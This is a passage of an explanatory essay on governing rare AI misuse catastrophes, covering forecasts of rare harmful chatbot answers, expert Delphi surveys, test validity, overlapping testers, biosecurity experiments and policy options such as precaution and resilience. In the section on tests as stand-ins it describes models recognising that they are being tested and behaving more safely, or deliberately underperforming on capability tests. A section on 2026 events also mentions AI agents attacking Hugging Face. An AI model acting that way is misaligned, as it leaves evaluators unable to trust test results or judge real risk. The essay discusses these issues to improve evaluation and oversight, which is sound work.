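Tests can also become too easy to distinguish between models. The institute uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate how long a task models can complete. By May 2026, the best models succeeded nearly every time on the longest of these, even with a tight limit on computing. When two developers' models both score 100%, the developers can't tell from the test which model is more dangerous.

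### From a thousand questions to a hundred thousand

Before it releases a model, a developer may ask it 1,000 harmful questions and get 1,000 refusals. By the rule of three, as many as 0.3% of such questions could still get a dangerous answer, or 300 in every 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the refusals by measuring how close each one came to being an answer. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question 99 times and answer it the hundredth time. The paper calls the chance of a dangerous answer the question's elicitation probability.

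Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test question, either by asking it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular dangerous answer.
2. Keep the ten questions with the highest probabilities, since the worst few questions often carry most of the risk.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line.
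4. Fit a line through the ten points, extend it to the worst question in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

If the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions, to 2.67 for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. That last question should get a dangerous answer about one time in 60, although the test of 1,000 questions almost certainly produced none.

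Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, with computer-generated questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they forecast the worst question in 90,000 from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. So when the forecast is one in 60, the true figure could easily be one in 6 or one in 600. Across their tests of the worst question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average question. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give the developer false confidence.

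The researchers also found that total risk can be high even when each question is very unlikely to get a dangerous answer. If each of 500,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting one, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is over 99%.

For centres that want to compare rules, this is more useful than counting failures. Two filters that both block all 1,000 test questions may have very different lines, and a developer can see this before anyone uses the model. But the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while popular chatbots answer billions of requests. Most of the experiments also counted only one specific wording as a dangerous answer, because that took little computation.

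The method also assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. An attacker who finds a question that works one time in 60 can ask it 60 times, post it online, or make small changes until it works every time. The forecast is therefore better suited to many casual users than to one patient attacker.

### What a panel of experts adds

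Some links in the chain have no test, such as how likely somebody with a dangerous pathogen is to decide to release it, so governments often ask experts about them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings for each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

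One of the 24 risks was the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. On average, they gave the highest level 21% if organisations and governments took no further precautions, and 12% if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The highest level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it includes a very expensive cyberattack that kills nobody. The risk also covers more than what most people would call misuse of a chatbot, since it includes autonomous weapons built by states.

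Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced probability estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, though for much worse events, such as the death of 800 million people.

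Five years without a catastrophe would do little to settle who was right, but experts can be scored on questions that can be answered sooner. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. They had overestimated both groups, and the large gap they predicted did not appear. One miss does not discredit expert judgement, but it is a reason to be careful with similar judgements that can't be checked against results.

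The experts in the survey disagreed most about the worst outcomes, which the average does not show. A mean of 21% could come from a panel in which everyone believes 21%, or from one in which half believe 2% and half believe 40%. In the second case, a government should find out what the two halves disagree about before it plans for 21%. If one half thinks DNA screening works and the other does not, test orders can help settle whether it does.

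Disagreement can thus supply some of the variety that Ostrom wanted from many centres and show which test to run next, but it cannot replace test results. If every expert has read the same reports and wrongly believes that novices cannot handle cells, averaging 272 answers will not remove the error. The Delphi method may make the error harder to notice, because experts who see one another's answers can converge without learning anything new about the world. Some disagreements are also about values. Saeri and colleagues note that more data won't settle how much responsibility the companies that supply computing power should bear.

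### A test is a stand-in

Tests, exercises and trials all measure something other than a catastrophe. A measurement's validity is how well it indicates what people care about, and each method has features that could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

| Method | May make the danger look larger | May make the danger look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | No safety filters; laboratory and materials supplied | Only eight weeks; older models |
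| Simulated network attack | No defenders; access already gained | Limit on computing |
| Forecast of rare answers | A keyword can count as useful instructions | Users who do not adapt; often only one wording counts |
| Expert survey | Volunteers who may be unusually worried | Scenarios that fit no category |

We cannot assume that the errors in the two columns cancel out, because nobody knows how large they are. Hospitals can check a blood test against the patients who later fall ill, but there has not yet been a misuse catastrophe to check against.

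A model may also recognise that it is being tested, for example because the company network it is working in has no employees. If it refuses harmful requests more reliably when it suspects a test, its developer's safeguards will look better than they are. If it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities, it will look less dangerous than it is. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from users' past requests, mainly so that the test resembles real use. Such requests should also be harder for a model to recognise as a test, but they won't cover new methods that future attackers try.

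A few months without a disaster are almost no evidence about a rare event, though sceptics sometimes treat the absence of disaster as the missing check. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports one such argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This would be a good objection to a prediction of catastrophe within weeks.

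A better check is whether test results predict smaller harms that happen often. Suppose a testing institute ranks five models by how well they attack simulated networks, and publishes the ranking before the models are released. A year later, it ranks them again by how many real break-ins criminals used them for, divided by each model's number of users. If the test had no predictive value, the two rankings would match perfectly only one time in 120. A match after a single year could therefore provide quite strong evidence that the test measures something real, even if no catastrophe had occurred.

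This would validate the test only in part. Most small break-ins probably come from people who would never attempt a catastrophe, and a test that predicts what amateurs do with a model may be a poor guide to what a skilled group would do. A developer with poor monitoring will also find fewer break-ins. But a test that failed to predict even the small harms would deserve much less trust on the large ones.

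Researchers can also check a cheap test against a more realistic one. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written biology benchmarks, but the biology trial gave reason to doubt that this would translate into a large benefit in the laboratory, at least for beginners using that year's models. The trial is also a stand-in for a real attack, but it is closer to what an attacker would have to do.

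### How much a second tester adds

A flaw stays hidden only if every tester misses it, so adding a tester can lower the risk, whereas adding a developer can raise it by giving attackers another way in. Suppose each of two tests catches 70% of a system's flaws. If they miss flaws independently, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the flaws, so together they catch 91%. If they miss the same flaws, together they still catch only 70%.

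The table adds an intermediate case in which a tenth of all flaws are invisible to every tester and the testers are otherwise independent.

| Testers, each catching 70% | Independent blind spots | A tenth of flaws invisible to all | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 86% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 90% | 70% |

In the middle case, hiring more testers of the same kind after the third adds very little. A less accurate tester with an unusual method might be more useful, if it could detect part of the tenth that the others cannot.

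The AI Security Institute and RAND both found that recent models can break into weak systems. They work in different countries and used different exercises, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. But neither exercise had active defenders, so the agreement is no evidence about defended networks. This shared blind spot is a common-cause failure of testing, and both organisations noticed it themselves. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests should include defenders, and the institute plans to add them.

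Testers can estimate the number of some of the flaws they have both missed by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and two independent testers find 70 each. They should have 49 in common, and 70 × 70 / 49 gives the right total of 100. If ten of the flaws are invisible to both testers and each still finds 70, they will have about 54 in common and the formula will give 90. The estimate includes flaws that either tester might have found with better luck, but not the ten that neither could find.

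Another way to look for blind spots is to plant flaws on purpose and see who finds them, but this covers only the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant. Developers may also prefer testers who think as they do, which is one argument for mandatory audits by testers they did not pick.

More testers also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of reporting a serious danger that does not exist, ten independent testers have about a 40% chance of producing at least one such report. This is usually tolerable when a second team can check the report in a week. It is a bigger problem if every alarm stops a release for months, and developers would then have good reason to want fewer testers.

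### Safeguards as experiments

So far the tests have mostly examined models. Evans, Beal and colleagues (2020), in *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, argue that safeguards should be examined too, because each rests on assumptions that people seldom check. A list of controlled pathogens assumes that we know which organisms to worry about. Export controls assume that threats are likely to come from abroad rather than a laboratory at home. They propose that anyone who adopts a rule state its assumptions as hypotheses, decide from the start how to measure whether they hold, and share the results, including failures and near misses.

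The main example is iGEM, a yearly competition in which about 6,000 students and community-laboratory members from more than 40 countries engineer living things. Each year its organisers hypothesise about how a change in the safety rules will affect the teams, then review the cases that tested the rules or that the rules failed to catch. The reviews showed that screening the teams' DNA against known pathogens raised false alarms and missed risky work that involved no known pathogen. iGEM therefore began to screen for what a sequence does instead of which organism it comes from. In 2016, a team claimed to be making a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. iGEM worked with experts to establish what the team had actually done, wrote one of the first policies on gene drives, and shared what it had learned.

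This is close to Ostrom's mechanism, and it happened without a disaster. But two of the article's writers sat on iGEM's safety committee, so the account is not independent. Students competing for a prize also have little reason to deceive the organisers, so the competition can show that a rule catches honest mistakes but is a weaker test of whether it would catch someone who had studied how to evade it.

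Their example of a missed opportunity is the FBI's biological unit, which decided to work with scientists and amateur laboratories as partners, on the theory that a dispersed science needs dispersed oversight. The unit first surveyed scientists' views of the police, which gave it a baseline. But it did not treat the partnership as a hypothesis or decide at the start how to measure success, which made it harder to tell whether the partnership worked.

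Evans and colleagues accept that the word "experiment" fits security imperfectly, since nobody designs a safeguard to fail catastrophically. The cleanest trial of an AI filter would switch it off for a random half of users and count the attacks, which would be reckless. A developer can instead hire people to attack two versions of the filter, or give a random half of its users an additional safeguard and compare the precursors to attacks in each half. Both designs leave every real user at least as well protected as before, but they produce weaker evidence, because hired attackers may lack the motives and skills of real ones, and real attackers can open accounts in both halves.

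In a 2020 article published early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Evans and colleagues found that nobody had a systematic way to learn which biosecurity rules worked. They asked governments and foundations to pay for a review of the experiments already under way. In a statement published by CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, Evans said it "should not take hundreds of thousands of corpses" to make people assess their safeguards. Because shared results can also help attackers, the article suggests that people can discuss the governance process more openly than the specific gaps.

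Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies a similar idea to AI regulation, though not as a reply to Evans and colleagues. He proposes treating policies as hypotheses and testing them first in computer simulations of how regulators, companies and users respond to one another. Each run is a hypothetical history, and a computer can produce thousands of them. Paz values the simulations for revealing side effects, such as a rule that pushes harmful uses from a regulated company to an unregulated one, and does not expect them to predict what will happen. A ministry could test a rule this way before any company had to follow it, but the simulated attackers would use only the methods of evasion that the programmers had given them.

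## Proposals for governing without trial and error

Suppose five AI developers each have a model that can guide a competent biologist through work on dangerous viruses. The same help is useful for making vaccines, so each developer must decide who gets it. They choose different rules, as Ostrom would have hoped. The percentages in the table are invented, and each is the chance that a skilled attacker using a false identity would be approved.

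| Who may use the advanced biological capabilities | Chance of approving the attacker |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company | 0% |
| Staff of registered high-security laboratories | 2% |
| People with a verified job at a university or company | 10% |
| Anyone who proves their identity and states a purpose | 20% |
| Any paying customer | 30% |

If the developers' mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries all five has a 51% chance of getting past at least one. Nobody knows the actual probabilities, and a few years without an attack would reveal very little about them. At least five schools of thought propose what to do instead of waiting for an attack. A government could combine several of them, but their supporters disagree about what to fund first and what evidence should change people's minds.

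### Redundancy without learning

One response is to value many centres as backups instead of expecting them to learn. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for this in a 1969 article on duplication in government. He describes a flight on which the rudder was damaged, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau thought that overlap between public agencies, which reformers usually call waste, could make government reliable in the same way.

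Farnam Street quotes Jonathan Bendor's later example of a car with independent brake circuits. The arithmetic is the same as for Ostrom's three fisheries, and the driver benefits even if nobody learns why a circuit failed.

Doran reports in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that some legal scholars defend overlapping welfare programmes on these grounds. Food stamps and a tax credit for low earners both relieve poverty, so one can still help if the other fails. But Doran doubts that Congress usually creates overlap for this reason. He traces it to committees that protect their jurisdiction, and notes that the United States had 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality. The five AI developers did not set out to back one another up either. They are competitors, and each gives an attacker another possible way in.

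A supporter of redundancy would therefore add a second check after the developers' own. Suppose a public health agency must also approve every customer, and it misses one attacker in ten. If the agency shares its decisions with all five developers, the attacker's chance of success falls from 51% to 5.1%. If each developer instead hired its own reviewer of the same quality, the chance would be 6.1%, because the attacker could try to fool five different reviewers.

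But extra safeguards can fail together or create new dangers. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* highlights a paper by Scott Sagan on why more guards at nuclear sites may produce less security. One reason is that every new guard might help a thief. *When failure is an option* (Downer, 2009) argues that aviation regulators' ideas about redundancy contain ambiguities and lead to imperfect predictions of how it works in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligent AI system with authority over people, and argues that normally independent checks would weaken together because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system.

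Something similar could happen with much simpler technology. If the agency and the developers all accept the same forged letter from a university, the agency might miss 60% of the attackers who had fooled a developer. An attacker's overall chance of success would then be 30%.

Defenders of redundancy can reply that people can test for independence before an attack. Suppose testers send 1,000 decoy applicants to the developer that verifies jobs, and it approves 100. If the agency also approves a tenth of decoys, and its mistakes are independent of the developer's, it should approve about ten of those 100. If it approves 60, the second check is much weaker than it looked. The test covers only the kinds of deception that the testers think of, but they can repeat it whenever somebody thinks of a new one.

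### A common minimum

Another approach is to let centres differ on most questions but set a common minimum where one weak rule endangers everybody. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that a central body could be limited to a group of linked issues, such as high-risk military uses of AI, though they do not propose a common minimum and are neutral about how centralisation should work. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for choosing which issues to govern internationally, since international cooperation takes substantial resources and many issues do not need it.

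Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a "federalized, polycentric governance architecture". They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and want each of the four to check the others. They borrow from the separation of powers and from federalism, which often combines a national minimum standard with local freedom to exceed it.

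Access to biological capabilities is a good candidate for a minimum standard because an attacker can go to whichever developer is least strict. The effect depends heavily on where governments set the minimum. If every developer had to be at least as strict as the one that verifies jobs, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 51% to 29%, and if every developer had to be at least as strict as the registered-laboratory rule, it would fall to 7.8%. Developers could still experiment with how to meet the standard, for example by comparing how quickly they approve genuine scientists, which they could measure every week.

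Cihon and colleagues use the Montreal Protocol to show what can go wrong without coordination. To protect the ozone layer, the treaty encouraged replacing the chemicals that damaged it with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, so one environmental treaty made the goals of another harder to reach. Governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

However, a mistake in a common rule affects everyone, and governments may take years to agree on the rule or correct it. Cihon and colleagues report that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a round of tariff cuts, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. An access rule written for today's models could be obsolete long before it took effect. Countries may also refuse to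 join a strict rule, and a weak rule that everybody accepts may leave the attacker's chance near 51%. *The Digital Gorilla* leaves this problem open for AI, because its proposals assume liberal democracies with market economies, and some leading developers are Chinese.

Supporters of a minimum can answer part of this objection by designing rules that can be changed. Cihon and colleagues mention rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, regular renegotiation, and agreements that countries can add parts to later. They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. A short rule about one dangerous capability should also be easier to negotiate than a treaty on AI in general, though the countries where the most capable developers are based would still have to join.

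This argument is also taking place within the United States. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Defenders of these laws call the states laboratories of democracy. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. The dispute is partly about federal pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject.

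Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media describe all these bills as "AI legislation", although their subjects range from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. A bill's subject affects whether states can act as laboratories. If two states have different rules for AI in hiring, researchers can compare whom employers hire. But if a developer sells the same model with the same safeguards in all fifty states, no state can learn whether its own rule on catastrophic misuse works better than its neighbour's, even if attacks are frequent. An attack could also harm people in every state, whereas Brandeis defended experiments that put only one state at risk.

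States can still help by writing rules that developers may then follow everywhere. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at Governor Newsom's request, set out principles for the state, which enacted SB 53 a few months later. A national law on catastrophic misuse could build on such work if it set minimum requirements and allowed states to go further. If it barred them from going further, any mistake in the law would apply nationwide and no state could correct it. If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing them, developers would have no common minimum standard.

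### Experiments that developers must explain

Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2018), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, are more hopeful about experiments. They study industries where neither regulators nor companies can foresee every danger, with Norwegian offshore oil and gas as a main case. Companies choose their own methods but must report problems, explain their decisions and revise what does not work. Everyone treats the rules as provisional. This is attractive for rare catastrophes because a company can no longer defend a rule just by pointing out that nothing has happened yet. INPO, the American nuclear industry's body, does something similar when chief executives hear one another's grades.

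In the biological case, the five developers would keep their different rules but meet with a regulator every three months. Each would report how many people it had approved, how many accounts it had later closed, and how many of 100 decoys its rule had approved. If the invented percentages were right, the decoy counts would be about 0, 2, 10, 20 and 30. Those counts would be enough to show that selling to any paying customer is riskier than verifying jobs. The difference between 10 and 20 would be barely large enough to rule out chance, so the developer that relies on identity checks could reasonably ask for another round before changing its rule, provided it explained what it was waiting for.

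*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it. A legal duty to run these tests would fit that view.

Peer review can fail because the peers may all be wrong, or may go easy on one another. Five competitors might quietly agree that stricter checks are bad for business. They may also favour whatever is easiest to justify, as the federal fisheries service did with New England's spawning grounds. A smaller company may fear that its rivals will use what they hear to take its customers.

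Supporters would therefore bring in outsiders. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could see things that never reach a written report, such as a manager overruling a reviewer who had doubts about a customer. But the company can restrict what evaluators see, and evaluators who work in its office for a year may come to share its assumptions.

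Illinois's audit law, SB 315, gives outside checking a basis in statute, so a developer can't drop it when the findings are unwelcome, as it could with a voluntary arrangement. The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. For polycentric learning, it matters more whether anyone compares the audits. If five auditors each report on one company, they may find five sets of problems without anyone noticing that one company's rule works much better than the others.

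### Precaution before the evidence arrives

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected trial and error for dangers that could end humanity, since nobody would be left to learn from the first error. He called for foresight and a willingness to pay for preventive action in advance. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He does not claim that anyone has drawn a black ball. If such a technology let small groups kill millions, he thinks preventing disaster might require extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance, though he acknowledges that these powers would themselves be dangerous.

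A cautious regulator would start all five developers on the registered-laboratory rule and forbid them to publish the model's weights until they had tested it, because nobody could undo publication. Suppose that publishing now rather than in a year is worth $100 million to users, but that publishing a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of $10 billion. If a year of testing would reveal the danger, the delay is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A cautious regulator therefore still has to estimate the risk. Estimates of 5% and 0.1% would lead to opposite decisions, and experts on AI risk disagree by more than that.

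Caution can also lead to deaths if it keeps capable models from people who are developing vaccines. The restrictions may never end, because a regulator who restricts access and then sees no attack can say that the restriction worked. If only a few laboratories have access, there is little evidence to prove the regulator wrong.

Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1986) describes a good way to govern when failures could be catastrophic. It examines how Americans had dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and threats to the atmosphere, and finds that people could combine precaution with learning by taking strict measures first, testing for the feared harm, and adjusting as they learned more. This is still trial and error, but it is meant to keep the early errors on the safe side.

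Genetic engineering is their most encouraging case. In the early 1970s, scientists worried that bacteria carrying foreign DNA might spread disease. They paused some experiments and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss precautions. The following year, the National Institutes of Health issued rules that banned certain experiments and required the rest to be contained more strictly the more dangerous they seemed. The agency began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, as tests and experience made the risks seem smaller.

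Genetic engineers could test the feared mechanism directly, for example by checking whether altered bacteria infected mice. Many of their laboratories also depended on government grants, which gave them a strong reason to comply. AI developers have neither advantage to the same degree, but they can still copy the sequence of starting with strict limits and relaxing them as evidence comes in. They might first give access to registered laboratories, then add people with verified jobs if fewer than 1% of decoys get through and laboratory trials show that the model gives novices little help. They should state in advance both these conditions and the results that would make them tighten the rule again.

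*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes a milder precaution, in which governments build the capacity to act before the risks and benefits of AI are unmistakable, because by the time they are, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. The paper assumes that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh the risks, especially under sensible governance. A government that followed this advice might train inspectors and set up secure ways to examine models without yet restricting any customers. If the danger turned out to be small, society would lose much less than it would under a ban.

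### Resilience and response

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that precaution could make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasts anticipation, which tries to prevent predicted harms, with resilience, the ability to recover from harms that nobody predicted. A society that allows only trials proven harmless also loses the trials that would have made it safer. Money it spends on imagined dangers is not available to deal with the unexpected ones that occur.

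Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt that governments can keep powerful models away from everyone who might misuse them, and they worry that trying will concentrate power. They would put defences closer to where an attack does its damage, as email filters do with fraudulent messages. Mengesha (February 2026) considers how to coordinate responses.

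In the biological case, this approach would leave the five access rules fairly open and spend the money on screening DNA orders, monitoring sewage for new viruses and making vaccines faster. These defences help whichever developer the attacker used, and most also help against natural diseases. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak twelve days sooner through sewage monitoring means that only an eighth as many people have caught the disease when it is found.

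Resilience also restores many of the conditions that Ostrom's argument depends on. Influenza returns every year and smaller outbreaks of other diseases are common, so health agencies in different places can try different detection methods and see which finds an outbreak first. They can copy the best method long before an attack. An engineered virus might behave differently, but the staff who collect samples and the laboratories that analyse them would be the same.

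However, these lessons may not extend to the worst case, and resilience accepts that some people will die before the response begins. Wildavsky himself accepted anticipation when people can predict a danger well. A pandemic that spread before symptoms appeared might kill millions, even with excellent monitoring. Defenders of resilience can reply that prevention fails too, and that strict rules at five developers don't constrain a sixth. This is a strong argument for spending more on defences than governments do now, but a weaker one for leaving access open, because a cheap identity check can prevent some attacks before hospitals have to respond to them.

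The new incident channel between the United States and China belongs mainly to this approach. The American government announced it on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios. The channel doesn't limit who may use biological capabilities. It would help in the first hours after an attack of unknown origin, when each government might suspect the other. The two countries could test it by sending a practice warning and timing the reply.

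### How each approach could find out that it was wrong

Each approach has some way of noticing its mistakes without a catastrophe, but each also has mistakes that it could easily miss.

| Approach | Sign of a mistake | Mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Decoys that fool one check usually fool the next | A shared weakness that no decoy exploits |
| Common minimum | Decoys get through at developers that obey the rule | A better rule that nobody may try |
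| Peer review | Results stay poor after several rounds of explanation | A belief that all the peers share |
| Precaution | Tests find little danger while genuine scientists wait months for access | A vaccine project that nobody started |
| Resilience | In exercises, the disease spreads faster than the response | A disease unlike any in the exercises |

Redundancy, a common minimum and peer review all rely here on decoy applicants. If the decoys are easier to recognise than real attackers, all three will look better than they are. A government that adopted all three would still have only one source of evidence, so it would be wise to pay for another test, such as having investigators look into a random sample of approved customers.

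### Waiting for a crisis

Many people in AI policy suspect that governments will do little until something terrible happens. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that competition between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies make binding cooperation close to impossible at present. They think a crisis could change that by making inaction too damaging. They stress that they do not want a crisis and that crises do not reliably produce good rules.

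Their most successful case is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to more limited changes. The malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. It exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or a plan.

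Their cautionary example is COVID-19, which led to few lasting international arrangements despite an estimated toll of about 19 million to 36 million excess deaths worldwide. Governments blamed one another, people disputed where the virus came from, and experts became politically divisive.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is more likely to lead to lasting cooperation if the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist. An AI-assisted pandemic could easily fail to meet the first three conditions. Investigators might take years to establish whether the release was deliberate and whether an AI system had helped, and countries with better hospitals would suffer less. It would resemble COVID-19 much more than the banking crisis. An attack on the world's payment systems would be more likely to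 lead to cooperation, but it might also be easier to recover from. The crises most likely to bring cooperation may therefore be those where preventing the first disaster mattered less.

Wilkinson and colleagues compare only three cases, chosen for their variety, so the comparison can't show how often crises lead to cooperation. It does count against the idea that a bigger disaster will produce a better response, since COVID-19 killed millions, while the much smaller WannaCry attack changed British policy. If all governments quickly agree on one rule after an attack, they may also agree on the wrong lesson.

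Their practical advice does not depend on the prediction. They recommend drafting agreements before a crisis, noting that a text on hydrofluorocarbons was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. They also want AI security institutes to have formal emergency powers, and diplomats to set up back-channels. The five developers could follow this advice now by agreeing to allow only registered laboratories access within a day if investigators suspect an AI-assisted release. They would have to agree in advance who decides whether the suspicion is serious enough.

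Events in 2026 give the argument some support. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by the end of September there was an accord in Washington and a channel to Beijing. The attack may not have led to either, and neither is the binding cooperation that Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind. But if smaller incidents can get governments and companies to negotiate, there is less reason to think that only a catastrophe will.

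### What one panel of experts thought feasible

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study in which 24 experts based in the United States judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The panel was not optimistic about most of them, and it became more sceptical about their feasibility as the study went on. It favoured voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. It rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

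These ratings are limited evidence against a common minimum and precaution, which both need rules that developers cannot ignore. The panel judged how desirable and feasible the measures were, not how well they would work. A mandatory rule could score badly because Congress seems unlikely to pass it, even if nothing else would stop the least careful developer. The panel was also small and came from one country. The late-2025 Delphi study of 272 international experts had a much broader panel, but it mainly covered risks and who should deal with them, so it cannot settle how well mandatory rules would work.

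The study's findings are also older than its publication date, because the experts answered in January and February 2025. The White House accord fits the experts' view that voluntary measures would be easier to achieve. Illinois has adopted an audit law, a measure from the bottom of their list, though Romanosky and colleagues did expect progress to depend partly on the states. They advise decision-makers to concentrate on what can be done without the federal government. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* likewise examines how business and civil society might fill some of the gaps, drawing partly on five tabletop exercises.

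Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours for researchers who look for risks, one of their more modest ideas but one that could make a difference to the five developers. A researcher who applies for biological access under a false name probably breaks the developer's terms of use, and may lose her account or face a lawsuit. With legal protection, she could send the same decoy applications to all five developers and publish how many each had approved, without revealing how the decoys got through.
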